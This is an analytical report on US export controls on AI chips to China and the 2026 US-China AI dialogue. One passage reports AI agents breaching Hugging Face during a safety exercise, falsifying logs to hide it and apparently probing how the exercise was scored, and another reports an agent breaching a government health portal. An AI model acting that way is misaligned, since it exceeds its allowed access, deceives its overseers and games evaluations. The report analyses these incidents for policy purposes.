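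BIS reviews all these applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social media companies, if the exporter reports the arrangement. It also does not cover data centers in the United States, because the chips in them have not been exported. A Chinese company can therefore rent a thousand H200s in Texas without triggering the rule, while the same rental in Thailand requires a license. This difference also favors American data centers.

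The rule separately requires a license to export AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, regardless of the chips' intended use. It exempts exports to buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, as long as the exporter files monthly reports. A large American cloud company can therefore build data centers in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one can. BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, which are normally a tool of trade policy.

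The rule also covers Chinese companies that design their own chips and have them made abroad. BIS removed some of the ways a foreign factory could show that such a chip was not restricted. The change affects companies in friendly countries too. Holland & Knight says Israeli designers of advanced chips can no longer qualify as "authorized" and will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

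Finally, BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its country caps and its control on model weights. The repeal removed the government's only export control on AI models two months after it accused China of copying them. Controlling weights does not prevent distillation, which copies a model using only its answers, so the repeal contradicts the accusation less than it appears to.

### The legal doubt

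BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that renting out computing power was not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that a cloud company sends its customer no goods, software or technology, so there is nothing for export law to control.

BIS itself seemed to think it needed new powers. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote use. The bill has not become law, and WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of the rule.

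The doubt is weakest for sales of new chips, because BIS has long used end-use controls and a physical chip crosses a border. It is less clear where a data center stands if it installed its chips lawfully years ago and now takes on a Chinese customer, since no chips move. BIS answers that changing from a permitted to a forbidden use counts as a "transfer (in-country)", a category it already regulates.

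BIS also reinterpreted an older rule. Since October 2023, companies have needed a license to send advanced chips abroad "for an entity" based in China. BIS now maintains that this phrase always covered cases in which a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data center, with more than half of its computing power. It advised companies to report themselves if they had violated the rule. Morrison Foerster calls these assertions about past arrangements "contestable". Companies had good reason to read the law differently, since BIS had told them that computing capacity was not an export and had then asked Congress for authority over it.

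### Nvidia, Megaspeed and the split in the cabinet

In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies normally present their rules as their own work. The wording made public a dispute between Lutnick's Commerce Department and other parts of the administration.

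Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought more than $4 billion of advanced Nvidia chips and rented computing power to Chinese firms. The Commerce Department investigated it over possible smuggling. Megaspeed said there was "no evidence" that it had sent chips to China.

The next day, Bessent publicly criticized the Commerce Department. In *Bessent says Commerce Department responsible for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*, Catalini and Rugaber reported his claim that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on an export control list. He said Commerce "has the pen". The Times reported that Lutnick had resisted tighter limits. Bessent also said that Trump wanted China to receive no Nvidia chips "above H100s", although the administration had approved H200s since January. A week later, he said the limit was the H200.

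The rule came out three days after his criticism. The scandal probably explains the rule's timing better than its content. At 132 pages, the rule was too long to have been drafted in those three days, and BIS had first asked cloud companies about controls on remote access in 2023. If Bessent's account is right, most of the national security departments had favored action against Megaspeed, and the department closest to the chip industry had held it up. Huang's resignation removed the industry's most influential advocate and made further delay embarrassing.

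On November 20, Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). He also said that the United States wanted to reduce its risks from China without cutting economic ties.

### Bills in Congress

Many members of Congress wanted stricter and more permanent controls than the administration did. Four bills received most of the attention:

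- **The Remote Access Security Act** would give BIS clear authority over the remote use of controlled technology. The House passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not followed by the time BIS issued its own rule.
- **The GAIN AI Act** would make chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. The Senate added it to the annual defense bill in October 2025, and negotiators removed it in December.
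- **The AI OVERWATCH Act** would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026.
- **The Chip Security Act** would require exported AI chips to have a means of verifying their location. Its sponsors introduced it in both chambers in May 2025.

Any bill that does not become law by January 3, 2027, lapses when the new Congress begins, and its sponsors must start again.

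The House vote on the remote access bill is better evidence that Congress accepted the security argument than the 2018 votes on the defense bill, because the remote access bill dealt only with export controls and cloud companies stood to lose business from it. The GAIN AI Act failed, but in January 2026 the administration adopted its central idea, that American customers should come first, as a condition for H200 licenses.

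John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". Three days later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published its figures on the H200 approvals. A future administration could reverse the November rule as easily as this one reversed the H20 ban, and a court could reject BIS's reading of its powers. The Remote Access Security Act would settle the question of BIS's powers, though BIS could still decide how strictly to use them.

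## What the chip controls have done to Chinese AI

Jake Sullivan called for the largest possible lead in advanced chips. Researchers can partly check progress toward that goal by estimating how many AI chips China has, how good the chips it makes are, and how far its models trail American ones. BIS also wanted to keep computing power from the Chinese military. Whether it has succeeded is much harder to check, because militaries do not disclose what hardware they have.

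It is hard to tell what effect the American controls have had, because nobody can observe how China's AI industry would have developed without them. Beijing has also discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips for its own reasons. A small Chinese share of the world's computing power is what one would expect if the controls worked, but it could also have other causes.

Researchers usually count computing power in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's 8-bit operations per second by those of Nvidia's H100. The unit leaves out memory, networking and software, so it tends to overstate how well Chinese chips perform.

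### How much computing power China has

Huawei runs one of China's largest AI data centers in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on November 6, 2026, puts its computing capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.

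Epoch's researchers used satellite images to count and measure the site's cooling units, calculated how much heat these could remove, and from that inferred how much electricity the machines inside were using. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were there, and arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. They made two rough checks on the power figure, using the site's electrical substation and its backup generators. However, satellite images cannot show what is inside the server racks, and little can be inferred from one site about a country that may spread its chips over many.

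Estimates for the whole country are less precise. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, one analyst at ChinaTalk added up chip shipments, domestic production, smuggling and rented capacity and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague estimated the total from the work Chinese AI systems do and got 2.8 million. The close match depends on the second estimate's assumption that 20% of China's chips are running at any moment. The colleague's own range of 10% to 30% would give anything from 1.9 million to 5.6 million.

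The Institute for Progress, which favors tighter controls, estimated China's 2026 total at 4.6 million and expected 8.8 million by the end of 2027, with about 65% of it on American-designed chips. It also estimated that the United States had roughly 16 times as much computing power for training AI as China. Estimates of China's total differ widely, but in all of them China is far behind the United States.

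### Chinese-made chips

The best evidence that the controls have had an effect comes from Huawei's factories and suppliers. In a separate report, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much slower, so its output comes to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the processing power of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

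The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which BIS restricted in December 2024. Epoch breaks down Huawei's 2026 production by where the memory comes from:

- 750,000 chips use a slower type of memory
- 430,000 use Samsung memory that Huawei stockpiled before the restriction, or memory smuggled in 2025
- 240,000 use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory
- 80,000 use other smuggled memory

Only about one chip in six has Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Huawei appears to have designed one version of the Ascend 950 around the shortage of this memory, for a stage of AI work in which slow memory matters less. Without the controls, Huawei could presumably have kept buying memory from Samsung. Controls on chipmaking machines also matter, since SMIC's best process fits about half as many transistors into a square millimeter as the TSMC process Nvidia is moving to.

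These are medians from a model with many uncertain inputs, and they cover only one company. Huawei has also had more foreign help than the controls were meant to allow. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, the main chip at Horinger, found processor silicon from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

Chinese chipmakers are rapidly gaining market share at home. In December 2025, the market research firm TrendForce (2025) expected them to supply about half of China's high-end AI chips in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, TrendForce later raised that forecast to nearly 90%, compared with a 45% share in 2025.

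Chinese companies' large share of the market doesn't show that China is self-sufficient, because it doesn't measure how many chips are sold. TrendForce expected these companies' shipments to grow by a little over 83%. If their share doubles while their shipments less than double, the total number of chips sold must fall slightly. In December TrendForce had expected the market to grow by more than 60%. On these figures, Chinese chips are mostly replacing Nvidia's and adding little to the total.

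Another research firm, IDC, counted 678,000 Nvidia chips shipped to China in the first half of 2026, which gave Nvidia a 34% share to Huawei's 28% (AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), citing Reuters). These figures are hard to reconcile with TrendForce's forecast or with Jensen Huang's remark in May that Nvidia's share was zero. The firms may define the market differently, and IDC may be counting chips that reached China indirectly.

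Beijing's own policies also contributed to the shift. Besides telling companies to hold off on the H20 and H200, it plans to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($294 billion) on data centers over five years, with at least 80% of core technology from domestic suppliers, as Fortune (2026) reported. Market shares reflect both Chinese and American policy, so they can't be used to isolate the effect of either.

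Chinese developers are also learning to use the domestic chips. DeepSeek is adopting Huawei's Ascend chips and moving its software libraries from CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, to CANN, Huawei's open-source equivalent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Chinese companies have found training the hardest work to move off Nvidia's chips. A group that included Huawei has made a start by refining an existing DeepSeek model on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. Neither case shows that a Chinese company can train a leading model on Chinese chips alone.

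### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies have obtained many Nvidia chips despite the controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's computing power at the time. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The researchers estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. First, they added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists had reported as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They discounted this total for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling. Second, they multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the chips each might sell in a year. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 and the second about 700,000.

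| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimates are similar partly because they share assumptions. ChinaTalk started from the 2024 figure by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Epoch used CNAS's numbers for sellers and sales.

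Epoch's export-side figure also depends heavily on two cases, which make up about nine-tenths of the reported total. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment, though the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of servers in China. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had far fewer chips in its data centers than it had imported. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

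The most important assumption is the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch used a median of 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. No direct evidence supports that number. Still, the reported cases alone are large enough to show that smuggling is a major source of Chinese computing power.

Smuggling figures leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that these make up about a fifth of China's computing power and a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Most of the overseas capacity the paper could link to Chinese tenants is in three data centers in Johor, Malaysia.

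The remote access rule of November 2026 targets this capacity. In ChinaTalk's model, every 10 percentage points of it that BIS cuts off would delay China's frontier computing power by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. The delay in AI models would probably be shorter. The estimate also assumes enforcement, which ChinaTalk doubts, partly because Trump has since pressed Nvidia's board into reinstating Huang.

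### How far Chinese models lag

To measure the lag, analysts usually take the best Chinese model's test scores and find when an American model first did as well. By this method, the best Chinese models in autumn 2026 were about six and a half months behind, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Tom's Hardware, in its article on Beijing's AI ambitions, gives a range of other figures:

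- Mozilla estimated in September that open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese, were three to six months behind.
- Epoch AI put Zhipu's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.
- Some estimates now run to nine months, on the assumption that American companies will succeed in blocking distillation.

On Artificial Analysis' index, which combines many tests, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. Part of the gap comes from a recent change in how the index works. All these comparisons cover only publicly released models.

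A lag of half a year is small for an industry with a sixteenth of its rival's computing power. The Institute for Progress calculated that this disparity in computing power should put China about 13 months behind, and that distillation closes roughly half of the gap (Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*). The 13-month figure comes from a model of how much progress computing power should produce. Better algorithms could also explain part of why the actual lag is shorter. In written testimony to the House Select Committee on the CCP, Brookings fellow Chan wrote that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and does not fully explain Chinese progress.

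The effects of the latest rule are only starting to appear. Zhipu missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, though the rule came too late that month to be the whole reason. A source told Reuters that the new restrictions could push the release into 2027. The gap between Moonshot's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all overseas computing power, according to Lin in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*.

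### The argument over DeepSeek

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. DeepSeek said the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1, cost about $6 million, not counting the research before it. After the release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

DeepSeek had done with limited hardware what American companies did with much more, so many people concluded that the controls had failed, or had even helped China by forcing its engineers to be efficient. DeepSeek also published the model's weights, so other developers could build on it. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026) argues that this open approach lets China innovate close to the frontier despite its shortage of computing power.

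The other reading is that R1 showed what a good team could do with American chips, and that the controls had not yet had time to work. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia H800s, which the October 2022 rule did not cover. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but argued that the United States would keep a large advantage in total computing power. A country needs that power to run AI across its economy as well as to train it. Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek and wants stricter controls, calls the existing ones "incredibly successful" and attributes the narrow gap between Chinese and American models to Chinese talent, loopholes and distillation.

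Chinese companies' actions since then support the second reading on one point, that clever engineering has not made the best chips unnecessary. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for data centers in Southeast Asia alone, which they would have had little reason to do if they could manage without them. ChinaTalk also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who found signs that four Chinese laboratories had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they could only have rented or smuggled, for six leading models.

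Chinese developers have found a way around each version of the rules, and a fair assessment of the controls has to count these workarounds, which defenders of the controls are too quick to set aside. With the workarounds included, the controls have made computing power scarcer and more expensive in China but have left its best models only months behind American ones.

### Did the controls push China toward open models?

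Scarcity may also have changed how Chinese developers work. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) combines six kinds of data: Chinese policy documents, releases of open models, activity on the software platform GitHub, research papers, records of the companies behind those papers, and US patents.

Their main test uses "forks", copies of a software project that developers make to work on it themselves. The researchers looked at forking in the weeks around four American policy dates: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, and the chip rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. They compared China with the United States, and projects related to large language models with other software.

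After these dates, forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week in the Chinese group, or about one extra fork per project every seven weeks, and by 0.012 in the American group. The rise was sharpest around the rules that restricted chips. Jin and colleagues also found that Chinese researchers began publishing relatively more on ways to save computing power, such as compressing models.

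The study has a serious weakness in how it identifies countries. It had no data on where developers were, so it assigned all activity up to hour 17 to China and all later activity to the United States. GitHub records times in UTC, so the "Chinese" group also includes the European working day and the morning on the US East Coast.

Timing also complicates the results. DeepSeek released V3 less than four weeks after the December 2024 rule, and that release alone could have set off a wave of copying. China was also promoting open-source software before the chip controls began. Jin and colleagues describe their results as an association, and the data do not support a stronger claim.

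The same study found that American researchers use Chinese open models about as readily as Chinese researchers do, but US patents almost never mention them. The study suggests that companies may use the models but prefer not to disclose it. If so, controls meant to protect an American lead may have helped Chinese models spread in the United States.

### What American suppliers lost

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls lost about $130 billion in market value. Their profits, employment and bank loans also fell. They tended to drop other Chinese customers too, including ones the controls did not cover, and the report found no sign that they replaced these customers with buyers in the United States or friendly countries.

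The study measures the effect of controls on particular customers better than the effect of the nationwide chip rules. A fall in share price also reflects investors' forecasts, which can be wrong.

The sales Nvidia has lost to US export controls are hard to measure. In the quarter that ended in July 2025, after Washington restricted the H20, Nvidia's sales of that chip fell by $4 billion, with none sold in China, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Yet its revenue from data-center computing rose 50% from a year earlier to $33.8 billion because demand elsewhere was so strong. Beijing's own restrictions have since made it even harder to tell which lost sales are due to Washington. A smaller supplier without Nvidia's other customers would probably feel the loss more.

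### The Chinese military

Most evidence on the People's Liberation Army's (PLA) access to AI chips comes from its published purchasing notices. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Chinese Military's Access to AI Chips* reports that researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined 24 contracts from 2020, before the nationwide controls. They identified 97 AI chips, nearly all American-designed, and found no orders for high-end AI chips from Chinese designers.

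The largest later study comes from WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) examines more than 3,800 military and government records from 2019 through 2025, of which more than 540 name a particular chip. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) counts 177 records for the A100 and 58 for the H100, both under export controls since October 2022. Some of the A100 records probably predate the controls.

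The buyers included cyber and missile units. The largest contract, worth about $55 million, was for a computing cluster at the National University of Defense Technology, which has been on the Entity List since 2015. Costello also found failed tenders, shortages and more use of shell companies. He concludes that the controls caused friction and raised costs but did not cut the military off.

*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by CSET researchers McFaul and Bresnick, identifies hundreds of requests for advanced American hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, one PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s for research on electromagnetic and infrared modeling. McFaul and Bresnick favor limits on China's access, but they write that they cannot assess from their documents how widely the PLA uses American chips. Many of the notices also require domestic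 technology.

A procurement notice shows what a military unit wanted to buy, and even a signed contract does not prove that the goods were delivered. The Wire China (2026) found that at least 23 of Nvidia's listed Chinese partners had won bids to supply military-linked organizations, but the records did not show that every deal included Nvidia products. Secret purchases do not appear in public records, so a fall in the number of notices could mean that the military is buying fewer chips or that it is keeping more of its purchases secret.

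None of these studies measures the military's total computing power before and after the controls, so there is no good public evidence on whether the controls have reduced it. The small quantities in the records suggest that reducing it would be difficult. Many requests are for a single server with eight chips, according to Thubron's *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims*. If smugglers have brought in hundreds of thousands of chips, a laboratory that needs 16 can probably get them.

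Nvidia replies that a few dozen second-hand chips would not power advanced military AI. In 2023 Zhou Chenming, a researcher at a Beijing military think tank, said that Chinese weapons mostly use older chips, according to the South China Morning Post's *New US export limits on AI chips won’t affect PLA immediately*. BIS had heard the same objection to its 2022 rule. Neither argument accounts for what a small number of chips can do with a model that someone else has trained.

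The controls may affect the military more through civilian AI. McFaul and Bresnick found PLA requests for DeepSeek models to help control groups of drones, translate documents and support cyberattacks. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of notices for DeepSeek-based tools in about six months of 2025. However, CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a study of 2,857 contract awards from 2023 and 2024, found that state-owned companies and research institutions with long-standing military ties still led civilian companies in military AI.

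If chip controls slow DeepSeek and Alibaba, they should also slow the parts of the PLA that use those companies' models. The PLA's delay would be about as long as the civilian developers' delay, which so far amounts to months. It would affect only new models, because the PLA can keep using any open model it has already downloaded.

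## The return to talks in 2026

The second Trump administration held no AI talks with China in its first year. In 2026, Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng also discussed it in New York. Each government published its own accounts of these meetings, and some of the main results appear in only one government's accounts or in neither's.

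### Why Washington changed its mind

Mythos, a model Anthropic introduced in April 2026, seems to have changed the administration's view. It was so good at breaking into computer systems that the company let only selected organizations use it. The next month, officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over Mythos in Washington and Beijing had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel for AI. Jake Sullivan, who had failed to interest Trump's team in the subject during the transition, said this had "all changed in the past few weeks".

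Many people in government and the AI industry saw Mythos as a cyberweapon that could break into government databases, banks and hospitals. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) was more cautious. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, but said the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

In July, AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An agent is a system that carries out a series of tasks on its own. Nearly 700 agents took part in the breach during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it, according to a Reuters report cited by the US government broadcaster VOA. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, concluded in August that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring the exercise. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent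 had breached a government health data portal.

Until then, Washington's security case had mostly been about Chinese military power. American chips could improve Chinese weapons, so the remedy was to withhold them. Mythos and the Hugging Face breach drew attention to a different danger, that a powerful model might be misused or act in ways its developer never intended. Withholding chips from China does nothing about an accident in an American laboratory, but a quick warning might limit the damage if the Chinese government can act on it in time.

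Both cases involved American models. This was awkward for Washington because, as the Los Angeles Times pointed out, China could argue that American companies were the ones pushing the world toward danger. But concern about dangerous models can also encourage the AI race. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

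The timing supports the officials' account of Mythos, because the discussions began within weeks of its release. But Trump was also about to make the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. Both governments needed results to announce, and a promise to talk about AI required little of either. The Hugging Face breach came two months after the Beijing summit, too late to have influenced the decision to resume talks, but it may help explain why American negotiators proposed a system of alerts in September.

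Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI center at the think tank CSIS, told the Los Angeles Times in May that there was "almost no support" among policymakers in Washington for formal discussions with China on governing AI. Many of them believed that the winner of the AI race would take everything, so they saw speed as the priority.

Some former officials argued for talks as a way to help Washington compete. In Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, called dialogue "self-preservation from a national security standpoint". She said it would show Washington where Chinese AI was going and where it was vulnerable, which Washington needed to know to exploit those weaknesses. Her remarks would give Chinese officials who read them good reason to say less in the talks.

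### Beijing, May

Just before the Beijing summit, a senior administration official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel of communication on AI but had not decided how formal it should be.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), dated May 17, reported that the presidents had agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". The two governments used "strategic stability" to describe their whole relationship, including trade, rather than in its narrower nuclear sense.

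Chow reported in July that the two countries had agreed to a new round of government talks on AI safety after the summit, but had announced few details. Four months passed before senior officials held those talks.

### New York, September 20

On September 20, Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met He Lifeng and Chinese trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's Manhattan headquarters. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He told reporters it was important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers, and presented the idea as a means of communication rather than a treaty.

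That proposal came from the American side alone. Li said only that the talks had been "not bad" and had included AI. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report in China Daily from the state news agency Xinhua, described "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges". Stanciuc notes that Xinhua listed AI alongside trade and investment and did not address the alert proposal.

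On September 24, China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI as part of the eighth round of trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The ministry later said that Bessent and He, who already led the trade talks, would also lead the AI dialogue.

Several outlets described the session due in November as the dialogue's first, but Beijing counted the September talks as the first. The White House also wrote of the "next exchange" in November, which implies an earlier one.

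### The Washington summit, September 24 and 25

At the White House on September 24, Xi said both countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI under human control. Trump said he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*, which adds that he had earlier dismissed warnings of catastrophe as a "hoax". His administration was nevertheless negotiating an alarm system for such dangers.

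The written results nevertheless agree on the main points. The White House published its list late on September 25 and China's foreign ministry published eight results the next day. Both governments reported that:

- they had established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits
- its next session would take place in November
- they would set up a communication channel for AI incidents

Beijing had therefore accepted, at least in outline, an idea it had not publicly acknowledged six days earlier. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two governments also said they would speed up work on military crisis communications. Both governments listed this work separately from the AI dialogue, and neither Bessent nor He runs a defense ministry.

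The two governments differed over what to call the technology. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said the presidents had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and called the new forum the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue. Trump had complained that "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported, and it kept calling the technology AI. The ministry did not contradict Trump, but the claim that the presidents agreed on the new term appears only in the American account.

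Many researchers use "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than any human, but the administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, including models already on sale. Neither government has said that the dialogue's name limits it to the most advanced systems.

The two governments disagreed more seriously about where the dialogue should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and said the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). On September 29, Trump said he did not want to govern AI with Xi, because that would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors, as Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：中美11月AI对话可聚焦风险分类分级标准等议题* reported.

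China's foreign ministry called the same dialogue an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone and said the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Beijing had taken much the same position on the United Nations in Geneva in 2024. Washington could accept exchanging information with China but did not want this to lead to an international system of rules.

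### Export controls "off the table"

In Geneva, Chinese delegates had turned the conversation to chips, and former Biden officials say the delegates demanded looser export controls as a condition for progress on AI safety. Greer, who attended the New York talks, says they did not do this there. *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026), in The Korea Times, also quotes Greer as saying that the American side had taken "off the table" all export controls "that are national security issues". China's foreign ministry left export controls out of its list of eight results.

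The security framing thus helped set the agenda. American officials could classify an export control as a security issue and refuse to discuss it, without having to defend it on its merits, even in talks about AI and security. The agenda therefore covered accidents and dangerous models but excluded the dispute over who gets the chips.

But American officials decide which controls count as security issues, and they can change their minds about what is negotiable, as they did with the affiliates rule in 2025. Greer's statement was therefore also a negotiating position, a signal to Beijing of what Washington was unwilling to trade that week.

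China's silence is more surprising, since Xi had complained about the controls to Biden both at Woodside and in Lima. Brookings fellow Kyle Chan thinks Beijing has become more comfortable with the existing controls as its own chip industry has improved. Paul Triolo, the China consultant who criticized the "small yard", says neither government wants to acknowledge progress on chips because opponents at home could attack it as a concession. The two explanations are compatible. If Beijing expected no concession and needed American chips less than before, it had little to gain from a public argument during a state visit.

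Triolo also warned that Chinese officials would regard any new control as a breach of the Busan truce. When BIS issued its remote access rule on November 16, China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. On December 1, the commerce ministry called the rule an attempt to suppress Chinese AI, according to HK01's *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白* (2026). Beijing had kept chips out of the AI dialogue in September, but it had not accepted the American view that the controls were a security matter beyond negotiation.

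China did not cancel the Shenzhen summit over the rule, although in 2024 it had suspended nuclear talks over arms sales to Taiwan. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argues in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that Beijing kept the summit because it saw the new curbs as a product of divisions within the administration, which made Trump its best hope of stopping them. Trump had also held back an arms package for Taiwan worth about $14 billion, so Beijing did not have the same grievance as in 2024.

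### How the dialogue and the incident channel are meant to work

The dialogue is a series of meetings where the two governments exchange views. The incident channel is meant to let one government reach the other quickly if something goes wrong between meetings.

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue on November 10, in a speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Earlier, he had said the talks could cover the threats of uncontrollable AI agents and of cyber and biological weapons capabilities spreading to non-state groups.

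In Geneva, technology officials from the White House and the State Department met a Chinese diplomat. The new dialogue's leaders, Bessent and He, are more senior and have direct access to their presidents. But their main responsibility is trade, and they would need other departments to assess a malfunctioning model. When a reporter asked on October 8 when the dialogue would meet, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning suggested asking the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026).

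The White House announced a channel "for SI incidents" but did not define an incident. It was also unclear what kinds of notifications each side would give (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). By mid-November, officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

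Officials and analysts have suggested several definitions. The most detailed Chinese proposal is in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, where Yuyuan Tantian, the state broadcaster's social media account, quotes people involved in Beijing's negotiations. They wanted the two governments to agree first on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviors amount to a serious loss of control. The Hugging Face breach is a useful test of how much the definitions differ.

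| Proposed by | What would trigger an alert | Would the Hugging Face breach qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| US negotiators | An AI incident serious enough to be a national security event | Unclear |
| Chinese negotiators | A model that escapes or gets out of control | Probably |
| Triolo | An AI agent that gains unauthorized access to internet resources in either country | Yes |
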